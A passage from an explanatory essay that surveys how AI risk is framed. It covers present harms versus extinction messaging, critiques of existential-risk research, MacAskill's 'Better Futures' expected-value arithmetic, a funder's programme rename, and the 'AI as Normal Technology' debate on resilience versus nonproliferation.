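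Campaigners may have their own reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. In a test with 1,063 respondents, messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raised concern. If they are right, someone who cared only about extinction might still do better to start by talking about jobs. But a campaign that gains support this way could lead to employment laws that do nothing to make the most capable systems safer.

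### Who decides what counts as a risk?

Another criticism concerns who defines the risks. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had worked on existential risk, argued that the field's most influential approach rests on moral views few people share. This approach combines longtermism with the hope that technology will bring an enormously valuable future. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of the far future, to recruit more widely, and to let the public help decide what to do.

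This criticism applies more to existential risk than to global catastrophe. A wider group of authors would probably still list a pandemic that killed a billion people, but might remove Ord's example of a permanent halt to technological progress.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that people shouldn't dismiss existential risk, but questions why wealthy groups in the global North get to call it the most important risk. Kenya, for example, had serious trouble with online misinformation before modern chatbots existed. This criticism partly applies to the present-harms side too, because its lists of harms come mostly from rich countries.

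Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in the academic literature on AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research and found 233 items. They removed duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

Bareis and colleagues found that many papers defined AI by comparing it with people, as if the two were rivals. Some assumed that AI would become conscious without explaining how. Others gave exact probabilities for events that nobody can observe. One paper, for instance, suggested that systems built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures look objective and so give their authors unearned authority. A similar concern led RAND's researchers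 not to rank AI by probability.

Bareis and colleagues' most important finding is that almost none of the papers they studied discussed the conditions that any powerful AI system would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and relations between governments. The papers present AI as an agent that simply keeps getting more capable. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and governments are building AI into society now.

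That is good advice, partly because governments can act on those conditions, for example by inspecting a data centre or refusing to approve a merger, whereas no superintelligence exists for them to regulate. But the review covers only part of the field, because its search left out the books, blogs and reports where much of the debate takes place. RAND's assessment covers institutions in detail, and the theory of gradual disempowerment, which appeared after the search, is almost entirely about economies and states.

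Bareis and colleagues also make mistakes about the people they criticise. They write that longtermists value future lives more than present ones, but most longtermists value both equally and point out that there could be far more future lives. They name the investor Marc Andreessen among people who helped to bring existential risk into American policy, although he has been one of the loudest opponents of that concern. These errors don't affect the researchers' reading of the 81 papers, but do weaken their account of who has gained from the debate.

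### Upside possibilities

Even a perfectly fair list of catastrophes would describe only what to avoid. *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks* (Karnofsky, 2013) pairs such a list with one of "global upside possibilities". The risks are events that might reverse, halt or greatly slow the rise in living standards, so they include a long failure to innovate as well as war and disease. The possibilities are an end to poverty, a much better life for everyone else, wiser decisions, more empathy between people, and developments such as space settlement that would make civilisation harder to destroy.

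Karnofsky thought any discussion of technology and catastrophe was incomplete if it left out these gains. He could imagine a future that would be at least as good as extinction would be bad. If economic and technological development were equally likely to lead to either outcome, he might still prefer development to stagnation.

That is a far bigger gamble than Jones's economic model supports under most of its assumptions, even when the payoff is unlimited wealth. Part of the difference is that Karnofsky was imagining more than wealth. He thought a wiser and better-connected civilisation would also face less danger afterwards. The comparison shows how much the acceptable risk depends on what people hope to gain, which a list of disasters leaves out.

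### The arithmetic of better futures

The philosopher William MacAskill developed the idea much further in a series of essays for Forethought, a research organisation. In the opening one, *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill separates two ways to improve the long run. "Surviving" means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" means making the future better if humanity does avoid them. A supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), puts this into a formula:

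expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the probability that humanity survives this century. F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill's example uses 80% for S and 10% for F, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk to survival would raise it to 1 × 0.1 = 10%, a gain of 2 points. Ensuring that any surviving future was the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. On these figures, improving the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing every threat to survival.

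The ratio changes greatly with the inputs:

| Chance of surviving | Quality if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best quality | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The argument depends mostly on the low figures for quality. MacAskill thinks a surviving civilisation could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what was possible, so the low figures don't mean he expects it to be miserable. One reason is that many things may need to go right at once. If a future's value were the product of ten factors, such as freedom, the treatment of animals and the use of resources in space, and people achieved 80% of what was possible on each, the total would be only 0.8^10,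 or about 11% of the maximum. A society might also make a moral mistake that it couldn't see, as societies that kept slaves did. For example, it might create billions of conscious AI systems and treat them as tools.

Someone with more ordinary values could reject the low figure. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live free and very happy lives, war has ended and nature has recovered. Many people would say this was most of what anyone could want. If we put its value at 90% of the best feasible future, expect to reach it if we survive, and keep the 80% chance of survival, then making survival certain would add 18 points of expected value. Making the future the best feasible one, if we survive, would add 8, so survival would have more than twice the scale. The arithmetic is sound, but it can't establish how much better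 the best future might be than this utopia.

Another argument in the supplement doesn't depend on such a low figure. It is that a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a quality of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a quality of 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they have saved is then worth 1.9% of the best one on average, compared with the 10% they would have expected beforehand.

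### When safety makes the future worse

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which this would be a mistake. Terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also lock in authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable. With the world government, the future's expected value is 95% of what it would be if there were no danger, compared with 99% without it. Someone who looked only at existential risk would still choose the world government, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

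Maxipok would be a safer guide if almost every possible future were either close to the best or close to worthless. Forethought considers several reasons to expect this, including that any decent civilisation might eventually discover what is right and act on it. But a dictator with permanent power might learn what was right and not care, and different groups might each control part of the future and use it differently. Many possible futures would then have middling value, and people today could affect which one came about.

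Some readers defended the rule in comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper. One pointed out that Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb, so an example where it fails doesn't refute it. The same reader suspected that most arrangements shutting out the best futures would destroy over 90% of the possible value, and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another thought preventing catastrophe was an easier goal to organise around, because the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but were much less likely to agree on which values should shape it.

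People with very different ideas of a good life can all sign a statement against extinction, which is probably the best practical argument for focusing on catastrophe. MacAskill tries to keep some of this advantage by not describing an ideal society. He proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions carefully and keep their options open. To keep options open, governments might agree to a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, or write treaties that expire unless renewed. But even this would mean asking the strongest countries and companies to give up advantages they could take now.

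### Can anyone make the far future better?

MacAskill himself regards tractability, or how much difference extra effort would make, as the strongest objection. *But is increasing the value of futures tractable*, a post written before the essays, sets out the problem. Researchers know the likely sources of extinction and some ways to reduce the risk, but they don't know the range of possible futures, and an action that helps in one might do harm in another. There is also very little evidence that anyone has deliberately steered a civilisation over thousands of years.

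*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives the example of a space treaty signed today, which might be worse than one written later with the help of advanced AI and might stand in its way. The post also objects that the future could be worse than nothing, for instance if humanity spread suffering animals or mistreated AI systems on an enormous scale. Making humanity more likely to survive and expand could then do harm. Forethought's formula leaves this out by assuming that the average surviving future is good.

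A reader of the earlier post replied that people have improved the future on purpose, by abolishing slavery, winning votes for women and banning poison gas. In each case they sought a concrete change in law or custom that would help people at the time, and the benefits lasted. These examples are encouraging, but they support working on injustices people can already see more than planning for distant centuries.

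The supplement's rough guesses are that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than that of survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Multiplied together, these would make work on flourishing 10 to 1,000 times more valuable. Yet the supplement concludes only that the two are at least of similar priority, and MacAskill says he isn't confident that flourishing comes first. That caution is sensible, since all three figures are guesses. Experience also gives it some support, because research on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago and became practical only after people had spent years on it.

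"Better Futures" covers some of what a list of catastrophes omits, including who holds power and whether AI systems deserve rights. It says much less about a young person who can't find a first job or a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening, because it judges actions mainly by their effects on the very long run. Helping those people would need a different argument, based on their own interests now.

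### A funder changes its label

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, renamed its "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" programme "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that some people had taken the old name to mean that the funder opposed AI, or even technological progress in general. But it pays for a good deal of scientific research and expects AI to bring enormous benefits if people handle it well. It also wanted a name that left room for work on those benefits. A less important reason was that it believed in saying what it is for instead of what it is against.

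The funder would not leave any area of grantmaking or change how it chose grants, and most of the work it funds would still aim to prevent catastrophe. It gave three reasons for this emphasis: markets neglect safety because everyone shares the benefit, competition encourages companies to spend too little on it, and governments have reacted slowly. It would keep funding technical safety research, policy work, and the training of more specialists, though it expected to broaden its grants over time.

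The announcement says that work on the benefits of AI could also be described as reducing the risk that humanity misses the best outcomes. Almost any hope can be described as a risk in this way, but Coefficient Giving thought a plainer name would serve its readers better. If "risk" covered every possible disappointment, the word would no longer help a funder choose between projects.

An institution can therefore adopt a new label without changing what it does. Two months before the announcement, Forethought's supplement had predicted that Open Philanthropy would not want to fund many of the areas that "Better Futures" recommends. The announcement called work on the greatest benefits promising but new, and promised no money for any particular project. Readers could test whether the new name matters by comparing the grants from before and after it.

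### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a rival framing in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, rather than to a new species or a weapon. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarises the argument in four points: AI's transformative effects will take decades; work will change a great deal, but people will still have it; the world is on track to deal with catastrophic risks, though there is more to do; and governments should improve resilience and help AI to spread.

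Calling AI a "normal" technology does not mean that it is unimportant or easy to predict, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. The guide predicts surprises and therefore recommends institutions that can adapt. It argues that this approach would help with diffuse harms as well as possible catastrophes.

Their case for slow change depends on the gap between what AI can do and what organisations do with it. A company has to turn a model into a product, reorganise people's work around it and satisfy regulators, and each step takes time. They make a separate case about safety in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue against nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI in a few hands, because it relies on a single barrier that fails if one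 company leaks its model or one country refuses to cooperate. Resilience instead spreads defences across society, through measures such as secure software and better monitoring of disease.

Events in 2026 support the economic argument so far. AI's abilities have grown very quickly, but its measured effects on total employment and productivity are still small. If economic change followed directly from capability, those effects should be much larger by now. But the essay is less than two years old, so nobody can yet confirm its forecast, which spans decades. The growing employment gap for young people in jobs exposed to AI also suggests that some effects arrive sooner than others.

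*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The objection has some force, because AI might do much of the work that slows adoption. A capable system could build products and redesign a company's procedures, though laws and people's habits would still take time to change. AI companies can also use their own models immediately, without waiting for customers to adopt them.

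The economic evidence is less reassuring about safety. An attacker doesn't need to reorganise a business or wait for a regulator, so the past year's rapid gains in AI hacking could do harm almost at once. Software companies such as Mozilla have also sped up their fixes, but a hospital or a water company may take much longer to install them. The slow adoption that protects jobs can therefore leave institutions exposed, which is a good reason to want useful AI to spread faster, as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

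Resilience is a strong answer to disasters that leave people able to respond, and to job losses that unemployment insurance can soften, but a weak one to extinction or a permanent takeover, after which nobody could recover. People who think those outcomes are very unlikely can reasonably rely on resilience, but those who put the chance at several per cent will also want limits on the most dangerous systems. Even limits that only delay the spread of those systems would give hospitals and water companies time to repair their software.
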